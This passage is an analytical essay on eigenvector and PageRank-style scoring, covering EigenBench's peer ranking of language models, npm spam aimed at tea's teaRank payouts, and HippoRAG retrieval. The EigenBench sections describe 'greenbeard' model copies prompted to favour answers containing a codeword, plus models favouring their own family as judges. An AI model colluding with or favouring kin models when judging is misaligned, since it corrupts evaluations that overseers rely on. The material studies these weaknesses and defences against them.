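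Aaronson's student Tyler Singer-Clark tried two versions of the score on programs playing a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal. The program that always cooperated ranked first when niceness ran from 0 to 1, but fell below the median when it ran from −1 to 1, which gave credit for punishing wrongdoers. Aaronson also imagines a society in which 98% of people are kind to one another and cruel to the other 2%, who are cruel in return. Both versions rate the majority almost perfectly good and the minority almost perfectly evil. He concludes that no such score can be the foundation of morality, because choosing among the versions is already a moral choice, but he thinks one could still be useful, as Google's rankings are.

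### Behaving well and judging well

The argument for weighting judges by their own scores is that a model that fits the values better also judges them better. Chang and colleagues say in a footnote that this probably depends on the values. They expect kind models to be better at judging kindness, but plainspoken models may be no better at judging plainspokenness. That seems right, since someone who never gives a blunt answer can still recognise one.

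They do not test the premise, but others have tested a similar one for general quality. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, ranked 15 models twice, by the quality of their answers and by their accuracy as judges. The rank correlation was 0.97 on a set of hard, mostly technical requests and 0.84 on a more open-ended set. GPT-4o supplied the verdicts for both rankings, so they may partly measure how closely each model resembles GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues also discarded more than half the comparisons because GPT-4o changed its verdict when the order of the answers was reversed, and the correlation was much lower without this filter. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports only a weak relationship between answering and judging under standard methods. Giving judges their own answers as a reference raised the correlation by 0.35 on average.

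Nordfors (2026), in *The Metanym Game*, criticizes EigenBench for using the same number as a model's score and as its weight as a judge. In his benchmark, twelve models write analogies that have to be factually true in several fields, then grade one another's work. He scores writing and judging separately. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first at spotting factual errors but fifth at avoiding them, while Claude Sonnet 4 ranked sixth at spotting them and second at avoiding them.

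His published ratings damage the premise less than this suggests. The rank correlation between factual writing and factual judging is about 0.80 across all twelve models, but only about 0.33 among the leading eight. Weak models are bad at both tasks, so a model's own score helps to identify poor judges but is much less useful for deciding which of the good models to trust. The judging scores are also unstable. One model scored 4.68, 3.81 and 0.01 in three separate runs.

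None of these experiments measured kindness or any other contested value. Nordfors thinks agreement between judges is a sign of competence only on factual questions. On matters of taste, he argues, agreement reflects shared convention, so weighting by it rewards the most conventional judge. EigenBench is mainly used for questions of this second kind.

### What the scores agree with

Chang and colleagues ranked eight models on kindness, conservatism and deep ecology, a philosophy that values nature for its own sake. Each ranking used about 30,000 comparisons over 1,000 scenarios. These are the kindness results, with each model's share of total trust worked out from its Elo rating. The last column is the rating out of 7 that the model gave itself in a survey.

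| Model | Elo | Share of trust | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1551 | 0.168 | 7.00 |
| Qwen 3 | 1538 | 0.156 | 7.00 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1530 | 0.149 | 6.13 |
| Kimi K2 | 1493 | 0.120 | 6.88 |
| GPT 4.1 | 1489 | 0.117 | 6.50 |
| Grok 4 | 1484 | 0.114 | 7.00 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 1447 | 0.092 | 6.25 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1435 | 0.086 | 6.50 |

These scores measure how much other models approve of a model's answers, not their effects. Nobody acted on the answers, so a warm one containing terrible advice could score well if the judges liked it.

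To see whether people would agree, Chang and colleagues collected about 400 judgements from each of seven people, including members of the research team. They measured the distance between two judges by adding up the differences in how much trust each gave every model. The average distance was 0.313, both between two people and between a person and a model. But the first average includes each person's distance from themselves, which is zero. Without those zeros, the average between people is about 0.37, so the models were slightly closer to the people than the people were to one another. Part of that gap may be noise, because each person judged far fewer pairs than each model did.

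All of these distances are large. The final kindness scores are only 0.19 away from a list that gives every model the same score. The comparison also covers individual model judges, so it does not test the eigenvector scores.

GPQA is a set of difficult science questions with known answers, so a ranking based on models' judgements of one another can be checked against their accuracy. Chang and colleagues asked 15 models to answer 448 questions and to choose between one another's answers, without telling them which were correct. The resulting ranking matched the order by accuracy for 93 of the 105 pairs of models, a Kendall correlation of 0.77, which a random ranking would almost never reach. Eleven of the twelve misordered pairs were among the nine most accurate models, and Kimi K2, third in accuracy, ranked eighth.

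GPQA is also an unusually easy case for the premise. Choosing the better of two multiple-choice answers is almost the same task as answering the question, so good answerers are bound to be good judges. Results on GPQA therefore give little reason to expect kind models to be good judges of kindness.

In a more relevant test, Chang and colleagues altered Llama 3.1 8B, which had scored lowest of six models on a list of values about being loving. Its score rose from 1426 to 1579 when it was instructed to follow the list, and to 1573 when it was instead fine-tuned on the list. The method therefore detects a large, deliberate change in behaviour.

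The scores are less reliable for small differences. In a group of four models, Grok 4 had 1501 points for kindness and GPT 4.1 had 1482. After Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku joined, Grok 4 had 1478 and GPT 4.1 had 1487, even though Chang and colleagues had rescaled the original four to keep their combined share of trust fixed. Removing the two Claude models, which also act as judges, therefore puts Grok 4 back in front. The choice of scenarios matters more. Among five models, Grok 4 gained 91 points and rose from fourth to second when the questions came from conversations with an AI assistant instead of Reddit. Rewording the list of values had less effect, with a standard deviation of at most 16 points for any model.

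### Weighted judges and equal judges

Chang and colleagues argue for the eigenvector over a plain average of the judges, but they report no comparison of the two. The published scores show roughly how much the choice could matter. The plain average for model j is the sum of T_ij over all judges, divided by N. The difference between the two scores is

Σ_i (t_i − 1/N) T_ij.

In the kindness ranking, three models have more than an equal share of trust, by a combined 0.097. Weighting judges by trust instead of equally therefore changes any model's score by at most 0.097 times the gap between its most and least favourable judges. If judges' trust in a model ranged from 0.10 to 0.20, a score of 0.15 would move by less than 0.01, or about 11 Elo points. That could swap two adjacent models in the ranking, but changing the scenarios has a larger effect.

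On GPQA the weights are even closer to equal. The trust scores range only from 0.048 to 0.076, while accuracy ranges from 31% to 84%, and the eigenvector shifts less than 5% of the total weight between judges. A plain average would probably have done about as well, so the GPQA result is good evidence for pooling the models' judgements but hardly any evidence for weighting them by the eigenvector.

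A plain average of models' grades for one another can also agree well with accuracy. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write questions, answer them and grade one another, then ranked each model by its mean grade from the others. On two existing tests with known answers, the rank correlation between these grades and accuracy was 0.88 for general truthfulness and 0.76 for mathematics. The same statistic is about 0.90 for EigenBench on GPQA, but the tests and models differ, so these figures do not show which method is better.

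Some judges deserve more weight than others. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) estimate each judge's reliability from the comparisons alone, and their method consistently beat averaging on tests of text quality. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) also reports gains over equal weighting. Both methods weight judges by how they judge, without assuming that models that answer well also judge well.

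EigenBench already limits the influence of random judges before it computes the eigenvector. A judge that chooses at random gives every model about the same strength, so the entries in its row of the trust matrix T are nearly equal. That row adds about the same amount to every model's score and barely affects the ranking, even when all judges are weighted equally.

### Judges that favour their own kind

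The eigenvector matters much more when the judges divide into camps. Chang and colleagues tested this with models they call greenbeards, after a hypothetical gene whose carriers recognise and help one another. They instructed copies of GPT 4.1 Mini to include the word "plebeian" in every answer and to prefer answers containing it when judging. They then added up to five of these copies to a group of three ordinary personas.

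The greenbeards' scores rose rapidly with their numbers. Chang and colleagues note that the original three scores hardly changed, but they had rescaled those three as a group, so this shows only that the gaps between them stayed about the same. The greenbeards did not always follow their instructions, and Chang and colleagues expect that a more forceful prompt would make them dominate once they were a majority.

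A camp may not need a majority. Suppose its members give a share g of their trust to the camp, and outsiders give it a share h. If x is the camp's combined score, then t = tT implies

x = gx + h(1−x), so x = h/(1 − g + h).

For example, two of five models might form a camp, with its members giving 0.9 of their scores to the camp (g) and outsiders giving it 0.2 (h). An equal share would be 0.4, so outsiders rate the camp's answers below average. A plain average of the judges gives the camp 0.48, but the eigenvector gives it 0.67, because each round of weighting adds weight to the judges who favor the camp. The method can't distinguish loyalty from approval, just as it can't detect links made only to raise a score.

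The formula also reverses the outcome for Aaronson's divided society. If each side gives 99% of its trust to its own members and 1% to the other side, x is 0.5 whatever the sizes of the two groups. The 2% minority gets half the total score, so its members each score far more than members of the majority. Aaronson's versions give the opposite result because they do not scale each person's niceness to sum to 1.

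Restarts limit the power of a camp. If 15% of the weight goes to trusted judges outside the camp at every step, the score of the camp of two falls from 0.67 to 0.42. Chang and colleagues tried something similar with six models and two people, sending restarts to the models in proportion to each person's trust in them. They present this as a way to combine human and model judgements, but do not use it in their main rankings.

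Models judging other models favour answers from their own family without being told to. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models judge one another's answers in 9,312 trials. No model judged its own answers, but each family's judge gave answers from its own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than the other judges gave the same answers.

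Comparing a judge's support for its own model family with its support for other families makes Qwen look heavily biased (16 points) and Yi unbiased, mainly because Qwen's answers were better. Comparing different judges' support for the same answers gives a bias of 7.6 points for both families. Judges may favor their own family partly because its text is familiar. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for how predictable each text was to the judge, the estimated family effect fell by 61%.

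Models can prefer their own answers even when the models' names are hidden. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and revealing the names reduced this bias by only about 8%. EigenBench's judges do not see names, but they may well have the same preference.

How much self-preference distorts an eigenvector score depends on whether it is equally strong in every model. Suppose each model keeps a fixed share of its trust for itself and divides the rest on merit. If all the models keep the same share, the scores do not change, because the random walk is equally likely to stay put at every model. If one keeps 20% and the others 10%, its score rises by 12.5% relative to theirs, or about 20 Elo points, which is more than the gap between first and second place for kindness. Margalit and colleagues avoid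 this by leaving out self-ratings, which on the truthfulness test correlated less well with accuracy (0.54) than ratings by others did (0.90). Leaving them out does not stop models from favouring others in the same family.

### Peer scores for single answers

Models can also use peer judgement to choose between individual answers. In *Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other* (2026), several models answer a medical question and score one another's reasoning, and the scores help select the final answer. The models' average scores had a 0.91 correlation with their accuracy when working alone. Phi-4 averaged 4.4, while the weaker DeepSeek-LLM-7B averaged 3.2. An answer key can show whether the selected answer was right, but there is no such check on EigenBench's kindness scores.

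## Software packages paid according to their dependents

Programmers build most software out of packages, bundles of code that other people have published. Each package lists the packages it needs in a file called a manifest, so a registry such as npm, the main one for JavaScript, already contains a dependency graph. Unpaid volunteers write many of the packages at the bottom of that graph. Max Howell, the creator of the package manager Homebrew, and Timothy Lewis founded a company, Tea.xyz, that set out to pay these volunteers in a new cryptocurrency according to a score based on PageRank. A high score was therefore worth money, and anyone could add links to get one.

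### What tea took a dependency to show

The score is called teaRank. In *A Decentralized Protocol for Open-Source Developers to Capture the Value They Create*, the company's white paper, Howell, Borrel and colleagues compare open source to a tower of bricks in which sponsors notice only the top. Whoever builds the top layer "carefully selects its dependencies", and the developers of those dependencies do the same further down. On this view, a dependency is an endorsement, and each package should pass score to the packages it uses.

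A maintainer claimed a package by adding a small file, tea.yaml, containing the address of a cryptocurrency wallet. Packages whose teaRank passed a threshold would receive tokens. theblock101's *What is Tea Protocol?*, a guide to the trial version, gives the threshold as 25 out of 100. The threshold was meant to stop spammers from registering, say, 100,000 worthless packages and collecting one token for each.

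The white paper leaves the formula for a later technical paper and says only that PageRank's defences against spam worked less well on packages than on web pages, because package authors write most of the data about their own packages. Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Susceptibility to Fraud of Monetary Incentive Mechanisms*, found that tea had published a brief description but not the code, so they reverse-engineered the calculation. The additions to PageRank included secret limits on the shape of a package's dependency tree.

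Howell and colleagues rejected paying by number of installations, partly because people could cheat by buying installations. But dependencies are even cheaper to create, because registering a package name is free and a dependency takes one line in a manifest (*what happened to tea*, 2026).

### The flood

Tea opened its trial in February 2024. Participants earned points that they expected to exchange for tokens. Some immediately sent tea.yaml files to other people's projects, hoping to claim the projects. Others published thousands of their own packages.

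In April 2024, Sonatype's *Devs flood npm with 15,000 packages to reward themselves with Tea 'tokens'* traced 13,995 packages to one developer. The packages contained code copied from real packages, and each depended on several of the others. The developer told Sonatype that the experiment had earned no rewards. Phylum's *Digital Detritus* describes a more direct method, in which spammers registered one package with tea and then published unregistered packages that listed it as a dependency. One registered package, far-web3-neck, had 7,721 dependents. Phylum counted 13,375 npm packages registered with tea, nearly all apparently spam, and another 53,513 connected to them through dependencies.

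These counts were probably far too low. Phylum's *The Great npm Garbage Patch* (2024) took a random sample of 900 from the roughly 890,000 packages that had first appeared on npm in the previous six months, and checked each for signs of tea spam. It estimated that 613,000 to 667,000 of the new packages were spam, or about five in seven.

Amazon's researchers found the next large wave in late 2025. According to AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign*, they switched on a new detection rule on October 24 and had found more than 150,000 packages by November 12. Many had almost no code of their own and depended on one another in circles. AWS calls this one of the largest floods in the history of open-source registries, but compares it only with Sonatype's 15,000. Phylum's estimate for 2024 was about four times as large.

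AWS also calls the packages "self-replicating". *Another Round of TEA Protocol Spam Floods npm* (Burckhardt, 2025) disputes this and seems right. The packages included a script that published new ones in an endless loop, but someone had to start it by hand, and the spam came from a dozen or so accounts created for the purpose. The packages contained no hidden attack on the people who installed them, and npm had taken them down by mid-November. They mainly burdened the registries and companies that scan new packages for malware.

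### Tea's response

In November 2025 tea stopped distributing rewards for the affected period and promised new anti-spam rules, but there is little sign of work on them. *what happened to tea* counts five changes to the protocol's public code from December to February and, apart from work on the underlying blockchain, none from then until June.

According to Blockworks' *Tea Protocol*, a disclosure that tea supplied in May 2026, tea still plans to use teaRank. It has set aside 15% of all tokens for package maintainers and "top dependencies", to be divided partly by teaRank and partly by cryptographic proof of who wrote the code. The disclosure also states that tea had checked trial participants' identities and looked for people using several accounts.

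Tea sold tokens to the public in September 2025, and official trading began on June 4, 2026. The price fell 75% in the first hour. A week later, all 100 billion tokens were worth about $7 million, according to *what happened to tea*. At that price, the maintainers' 15% is worth roughly $1 million. Participants who had passed the identity checks complained that tea now called them ineligible for free tokens, though tea had not yet said whether it would give any out.

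*Wash-building in contribution protocols is not a Sybil problem* distinguishes fake people from fake value. An identity check can catch a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many. But a hundred real people can all pass the check, each publish a worthless package, and make their packages depend on one another.

### What a fake package is worth

The secrecy around teaRank makes it impossible to say exactly what each spammer gained, but ordinary PageRank shows why the method was attractive. Suppose a registry holds a million packages, with α = 0.85 and uniform restarts. Every package gets at least 0.15/1,000,000 of the total score, or 0.00000015, just for existing. If nothing depends on a fake package, that is all it has. If its only dependency is the spammer's target, it passes 85% of that amount on. With 150,000 such packages, the target receives

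150,000 × 0.85 × 0.00000015 = 0.019125.

That is about 1.9% of all score, or 127,500 times the minimum. The target needs no real users at all.

The figure leaves out the rule for end nodes (packages that depend on nothing), which can inflate the target's share much further. If the target is an end node and the walk stays put when it reaches one, the target's share becomes 0.019125/0.15, or 12.75%.

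Circles help the spammer too. Suppose the target also depends on all 150,000 fakes, so that every link in the group leads to another member. The score it sends out comes back, reduced by 0.85 for each of the two steps. The target's share is then

0.019125 / (1 − 0.85²) ≈ 0.069,

or nearly 7%. The fakes hold a further 8%. Together the group has 15%, exactly its share of the million packages, because no score leaves it. Adding more links inside a closed group can move that 15% around but can't increase it. To get more, the spammer has to publish more packages or attract a link from outside.

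Tea's threshold stops someone from getting paid for thousands of low-scoring packages. It does little against a spammer who uses those packages to raise one target package's score above the threshold, and it gives the spammer a reason to do so, since packages below the threshold earn nothing.

Dividing each package's score among its dependencies gives some protection. If each fake also lists nine real packages, perhaps to look more convincing, the target gets only a tenth as much, or about 0.19%. The rest goes to the real packages, whose maintainers did not request it. Packages can also gain unrequested dependents without any reward scheme. *On the Diversity of Software Package Popularity Metrics* (2019) describes a 2016 program that generated npm packages with very long dependency lists, which raised the download and dependent counts of the packages listed.

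Counting indirect dependents is another possible defence. Swierzy and colleagues identified 71,710 fake packages on npm. Of the 1,000 packages with the most direct dependents, 532 were fake, but none of the top 1,000 were fake when indirect dependents were also counted. This is probably because a closed group of 71,710 packages can give each member at most 71,709 dependents, and the most basic real packages have more. However, this protects only the top of the list, and a spammer may be able to pass a payment threshold without reaching the top. Adding more fake packages to the group would also raise the limit.

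### Restarting only at trusted packages

All the score in these examples comes from restarts that land on fake packages. Personalised PageRank can limit restarts to a set of trusted packages. If no chain of dependencies leads from those packages to the spam, the walk never reaches it. The 150,000 fakes and their target then have a score of zero, and adding more fakes would not change this.

*Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) applied the idea of trusted starting points to the web, and EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers serve the same purpose in file sharing. Swierzy and colleagues recommend trusted starting points for software metrics too. The white paper suggests something similar, that value could enter the graph at "apex points" and flow down from there. If tea had restricted those points to a vetted list, and scored packages only by what flowed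 from them, publishing fake dependents would have been useless.

The spammer then needs one link from the trusted region, and could get it by persuading a single maintainer or breaking into a single account. Suppose 1,000 trusted packages share the restarts equally, so that each has a score of at least 0.00015. If one of them has ten dependencies and the spammer's package is among them, the spammer's package gets 0.85 × 0.00015/10, or about 0.0000128. This is as much as 100 fake packages would have supplied under uniform restarts.

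The white paper describes how this can happen. A hacker won the trust of the author of event-stream, a package that more than 1,500 others relied on, and made it depend on a malicious package that stole bitcoin credentials. If a trusted set had included event-stream, or any package that used it, the malicious package would have received a positive score.

So the trusted set needs guarding. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (2018) proves that Min-PPR, a variant of personalised PageRank, resists spam well without badly distorting the ranking of honest nodes if random walks spread quickly through the network. It also yields a cost for each node, which shows where to concentrate the search for spam. But no ranking resists spam unless its operator tries to detect it.

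Someone also has to choose the restart set, and that choice affects how much packages are paid. If restarts go to 1,000 packages instead of a million, each package in the set is guaranteed 1,000 times the old minimum, even if nobody uses it. One way to avoid this is to fill the set with finished applications and pay only the packages they depend on. The choice of applications would still favour some programming languages and industries over others.

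Trusted restarts disadvantage new packages most. Under uniform restarts, a new package with no dependents still gets the minimum score. Under trusted restarts, its score is zero and stays zero, even if 500 honest newcomers adopt it, until something in the trusted region depends on it or on one of them. This disadvantages developers whom a funding scheme might want to encourage.

Howell and colleagues wrote that relying on a central issuer of trust certificates would be "contrary to [tea's] core". They proposed paid reviewers called "tea tasters", who would stake tokens on their verdicts and lose some if they were wrong. Phylum saw nothing to stop a spammer from reviewing their own packages under another name. However, according to the May 2026 disclosure, a Swiss association runs the protocol, and treasury payments need approval from three of five key holders. An organisation that already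 controls the money could also publish a list of trusted packages.

Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which Swierzy and colleagues compare with tea, uses no formula. Applicants explain in writing why their project matters, then staff technologists and outside experts review the application, which can take six months. Swierzy and colleagues judge the fund highly resistant to fraud. It had €17 million to spend in 2024, and it can only consider projects that apply or that its staff find. Trusted restarts seem to belong between the two approaches, since people would vet a few hundred packages and the random walk would score the rest based on those.

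### What an honest dependency shows

If nobody cheats, a high score means that many packages use this one, directly or through others, so a lot of software may be exposed if it has a security flaw. The score doesn't measure whether the package is good or hard to do without.

The removal of left-pad from npm in 2016 is about as close to a natural experiment as this field has. Left-pad was 11 lines of code that added characters to the start of a piece of text until it reached a given length. When its author withdrew it, builds failed at companies all over the world, many of which had never heard of it. Left-pad was extremely influential if we measure influence by what breaks when a package is deleted, but had almost no influence if we measure it by how hard the package is to replace, since any competent programmer could rewrite it in minutes. PageRank would give it the same score as a cryptography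 library that had the same pattern of dependents but took experts ten years to get right.

Dependencies also differ in how much they contribute. A program may use one package for nearly everything it does and another only to colour its error messages, yet PageRank gives them equal shares. Some declared dependencies are never used, and some are false. Phylum found a package called sournoise whose npm page listed axios, a very popular package, as its only dependency. Its manifest fetched a piece of tea spam under that name instead, so axios gained a dependent that did not use it.

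*On the Diversity of Software Package Popularity Metrics* reports that most measures of a package's popularity on npm do not correlate strongly with one another. They evidently capture different things, so who gets paid will depend on which measure a payment scheme uses.

### Asking people what each link is worth

Deep Funding, a scheme that Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin helped launch in late 2024, tries to measure how much each dependency matters. Its graph links Ethereum, a blockchain, to the projects it relies on, and links those projects to the packages they use. Each link's weight is the share of credit for a project that belongs to one of its dependencies. There are far too many links for people to weigh them all, so competitors submit AI models that fill in every weight. Human jurors answer questions about a small sample, such as which of two dependencies has been more valuable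 to a project and by how much. The submissions that best match the jurors' answers determine how the money is divided.

Credit is still a sum over paths, but the links have different weights. Suppose a project receives 100 units of credit and has two dependencies. PageRank at α = 0.85 passes 42.5 to each. If jurors decide that the project's own work deserves 40% of the credit and that one dependency matters nine times as much as the other, the dependencies get 54 and 6. The share a project keeps can also vary between projects, whereas α is the same for every node.

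Deep Funding starts credit only at Ethereum, which gives it the protection of trusted restarts. Publishing 150,000 packages that depend on a target would earn the target nothing. A spammer who tricked a real project into adding a dependency would get a link, but a juror or a good model could give that link a weight near zero, whereas tea's scheme, like plain PageRank, passes credit along every link.

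The weights are only as good as the jurors' answers. Jurors may know a project well but know little about its dependencies, and those who work on a package may overrate it, much as language models tend to favour their own answers. A model can also win by predicting the jurors' mistakes. If jurors favour famous packages, for example, a model that weights packages by fame will match their answers well.

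Even perfect jurors would be dividing a fixed sum. That is a reasonable way to split a budget but, like PageRank, a poor guide to what would break if a package failed. To decide which package to protect first, it would be better to ask the jurors how long each package would take to replace.

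## Documents retrieved for a question

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection of documents for passages related to a question and puts them in a language model's prompt. The model then answers using both those passages and what it learned in training.

The usual search method turns the question and every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning, and retrieves the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Because it compares each passage with the question separately, it can miss the second of two passages an answer needs if that passage has little in common with the question. If someone asks which county a footballer's birthplace is in, the question doesn't name the town, so the passage about the town may rank low.

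Personalised PageRank can reach the second passage through the first, if something links them. Package authors declare their dependencies, but a language model has to extract the links between passages from the text. Such a link means only that a passage mentions two things together or that two phrases look alike.

### HippoRAG

The best-known system of this kind is HippoRAG, which Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *HippoRAG*, modelled on a theory that the brain's hippocampus stores an index of associations between memories. It builds its graph once, before any question arrives:

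1. A language model lists the named entities in each passage, then writes the passage's facts as triples, such as (Alhandra, born in, Vila Franca de Xira). Each phrase becomes a node and each triple becomes a link.
2. An embedding model links any two phrases whose similarity is above 0.8, so that different names for the same thing are connected.

The remaining steps run for each question:

3. A language model extracts the question's named entities, and the embedding model matches each one to the most similar node.
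4. These nodes become the restart nodes. They begin with equal weights, which the system divides by the number of passages each node came from, so rare entities count for more.
5. Personalised PageRank runs with α = 0.5.
6. Each passage's score is the sum of the scores of its phrases, counting a phrase once for every time it appears.

At α = 0.5 the walk follows one link on average before restarting, so most of the score stays close to the question's entities. Many of the links it follows record similarity rather than facts. In one test collection of 11,656 passages, the language model extracted 107,448 distinct triples, and the embedding model added up to 191,636 similarity links.

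One example from Gutiérrez and colleagues is the question "In which district was Alhandra born?" Alhandra is a Portuguese footballer, and one passage gives his birthplace as Vila Franca de Xira, Lisbon. A second passage places Vila Franca de Xira in the Lisbon District but does not mention him. The question names only Alhandra, so every restart goes to his node.

The calculation is small enough to do by hand if the graph contains only these two passages' triples, with equally weighted links that the walk can follow in either direction. Alhandra has six links, so each of his neighbours receives a twelfth of his score directly. The scores settle at 0.623 for Alhandra, 0.069 for Vila Franca de Xira and 0.057 for Lisbon, and the other phrases share the rest. Counting each phrase once, the first passage scores 0.96 and the second 0.17. These scores add up to more than 1 because the passages share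 two phrases. A passage with no connection to Alhandra scores zero, however often it uses the word "district". On the full graph, HippoRAG also ranked these two passages first and second. An embedding search found the first passage, but its next two results were unrelated.

A question can also name two entities, as in "Which Stanford professor works on the neuroscience of Alzheimer's?" The formula is linear in the restart distribution, so the result is a weighted average of the scores from two walks, one restarting at Stanford and one at Alzheimer's. A professor connected to both gets a score from both walks. In this hand-built example, HippoRAG ranked Thomas Südhof first, while the embedding search left him out of its top three. But an average doesn't require a connection to both entities, so someone very close to Stanford alone could outrank him.

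### What happens without the walk

Gutiérrez and colleagues tested HippoRAG on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, MuSiQue, 2WikiMultiHopQA (2Wiki) and HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one passage. The main measure was recall@5, the percentage of the needed passages that appear in the top five results. They compared HippoRAG with ColBERTv2, a strong embedding method at the time. They also tried each of two simpler rules in place of the walk. One scored only the question's entities, and the other also gave a little weight to their direct neighbours.

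| Method | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColBERTv2 | 49.2 | 68.2 | 79.3 |
| HippoRAG | 51.9 | 89.1 | 77.7 |
| Question's entities only | 41.0 | 61.4 | 66.2 |
| Entities and direct neighbours | 38.5 | 74.7 | 64.5 |

This is good evidence that the walk contributes something. Without it, the same graph and entities do worse than embedding search on MuSiQue and HotpotQA, and on 2Wiki the better of the two simpler rules scores 14 points below HippoRAG. The comparison doesn't show that PageRank is the best way to spread score through the graph, because the only alternative that spread score stopped after one link.

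The gains are also uneven. HippoRAG raised recall by 21 points on 2Wiki and by less than 3 on MuSiQue, but lowered it on HotpotQA. Gutiérrez and colleagues note that 2Wiki's questions are built around named entities, which suits the method. Answer quality followed the same pattern. F1, which scores the overlap in words between an answer and the correct one, rose from 43.3 to 59.5 on 2Wiki and from 26.4 to 29.8 on MuSiQue, but fell from 57.7 to 55.0 on HotpotQA.

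Another way to reach the second passage is to search, have a language model reason about the results, and search again. HippoRAG's answers were about as good as this method's or better, and its retrieval was 10 to 30 times cheaper. Using HippoRAG for each search in the repeated method raised that method's recall on 2Wiki from 74.4 to 93.9.

Gutiérrez and colleagues examined 100 of HippoRAG's errors on MuSiQue and attributed 24 to the PageRank walk, 28 to faulty triples, and 48 to reducing the question to its named entities. For example, the system kept only "Windows 8" from a question about when an internet browser's version of Windows 8 became available.

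### HippoRAG 2

A year later, many of the same researchers addressed this weakness in *From RAG to Memory* (Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025). Their system, HippoRAG 2, makes each passage a node linked to the phrases it contains. It compares the whole question with the triples, keeps the five most similar, and has a language model discard the irrelevant ones. Up to five phrases from the remaining triples become restart nodes. Every passage in the collection is also a restart node, weighted by 0.05 times its similarity to the question. The system then ranks passages by their own PageRank scores. If no triples remain, it skips the graph and returns the embedding search results.

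The worked example is the question "What county is Erik Hort's birthplace a part of?" Hort is an American soccer player born in Montebello, New York. The surviving triples give his birthplace as Montebello and as New York, so the restart weights are 1.0 for Montebello, 0.995 for Erik Hort and 0.989 for New York. The passage about Hort has the highest restart weight of any passage, 0.05. The walk then ranks the passage about Montebello third, and that passage contains the answer, Rockland County.

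In this example, matching the question to triples already leads from Hort to Montebello, so the walk only has to get from Montebello to the passage about it.

The small passage weights may also matter more than their size suggests. MuSiQue has 11,656 passages, so if their weights averaged 0.001, they would together outweigh the three phrases by about four to one. Restarts spread across the whole collection in this way mix in something close to ordinary PageRank, which depends little on the question.

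Gutiérrez and colleagues compared HippoRAG 2 with NV-Embed-v2, a much stronger embedding model than ColBERTv2. The first two datasets in this table have simpler questions that can usually be answered from one passage.

| Dataset | Recall@5, embeddings | Recall@5, HippoRAG 2 | Answer F1, embeddings | Answer F1, HippoRAG 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 75.4 | 78.0 | 61.9 | 63.3 |
| PopQA | 51.0 | 51.7 | 55.7 | 56.2 |
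| MuSiQue | 69.7 | 74.7 | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| 2Wiki | 76.5 | 90.4 | 61.5 | 71.0 |
| HotpotQA | 94.5 | 96.3 | 75.3 | 75.5 |

HippoRAG 2 has the highest score in every row, but plain embedding search with the better model, NV-Embed-v2, beats the original HippoRAG on most tests. Even when the original also used NV-Embed-v2, its answers scored 35.1 on MuSiQue and 63.5 on HotpotQA, about 11 points below plain embedding search on both. It still scored higher than plain search on 2Wiki, with 71.8.

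It is unclear how much of HippoRAG 2's advantage comes from PageRank, because the published ablations never remove the walk alone. Across the three multi-step datasets, average recall was 87.1 for the full system, 81.0 without passage nodes and 86.4 without the filter. Recall fell to 74.6 when the system matched the question's entities to nodes, as the original HippoRAG did, so choosing better restart nodes made a large difference. In half of 100 analyzed questions with incomplete retrieval, most of the restart phrases came from the right documents, and Gutiérrez and colleagues attribute those failures to the graph search.

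### Comparisons from other groups

Other researchers have found smaller benefits from graph retrieval. *ISO-RAG* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested plain personalised PageRank on the same three datasets. Its recall@5 was nearly the same as that of embedding search on HotpotQA (81.75 against 81.90) and 2Wiki (69.05 against 69.43), but much higher on MuSiQue (70.10 against 52.40). With ten results instead of five, PageRank did better on all three. This suggests that the walk often finds the missing passage but ranks it too low for a short prompt.

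Zhang and colleagues also added PageRank to GraphRAG, a system that organises documents into a graph with summaries. Recall@5 fell from 85.25 to 71.45 on HotpotQA but rose from 59.00 to 63.20 on MuSiQue. In their tests, HippoRAG 2 beat embedding search on 2Wiki by less than one point, compared with 14 points in Gutiérrez and colleagues' own test. The setup may explain the difference, since Zhang and colleagues used another embedding model and a graph that links passages if they occur together in a training example.

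*PAGE-RAG* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a graph baseline that linked candidate sentences in the style of GraphRAG and chose five for the prompt. The baseline's average answer F1 was 51.6, compared with 58.0 for the five sentences ranked highest by the embedding model NV-Embed-v2. The baseline does not use PageRank, so the result is stronger evidence against relying on links in general than against PageRank.

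Deng and colleagues explain the result with the phrase "connectivity is not support." In their example, the question is where the composer of the film *Interstellar* was born. The film links to both its composer, Hans Zimmer, and its director, Christopher Nolan. Passages about Nolan are just as well connected to the question, but they support the wrong answer. Their system keeps the links but scores each path for its relevance and for how specific the shared entities are. Without that scoring, its answer F1 falls from 65.0 to 50.6.

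Both groups were promoting rival systems, so they had little reason to tune the baselines carefully. Still, the benefit of graph retrieval depends on the dataset, the embedding model and how the graph was built.

### Walks that drift to hubs

In both versions of HippoRAG, only the restarts depend on the question. The transition matrix P is the same for every question, so a walk that reaches the Marie Curie node leaves along the same links with the same probabilities, whether someone asked about her discoveries or her education.

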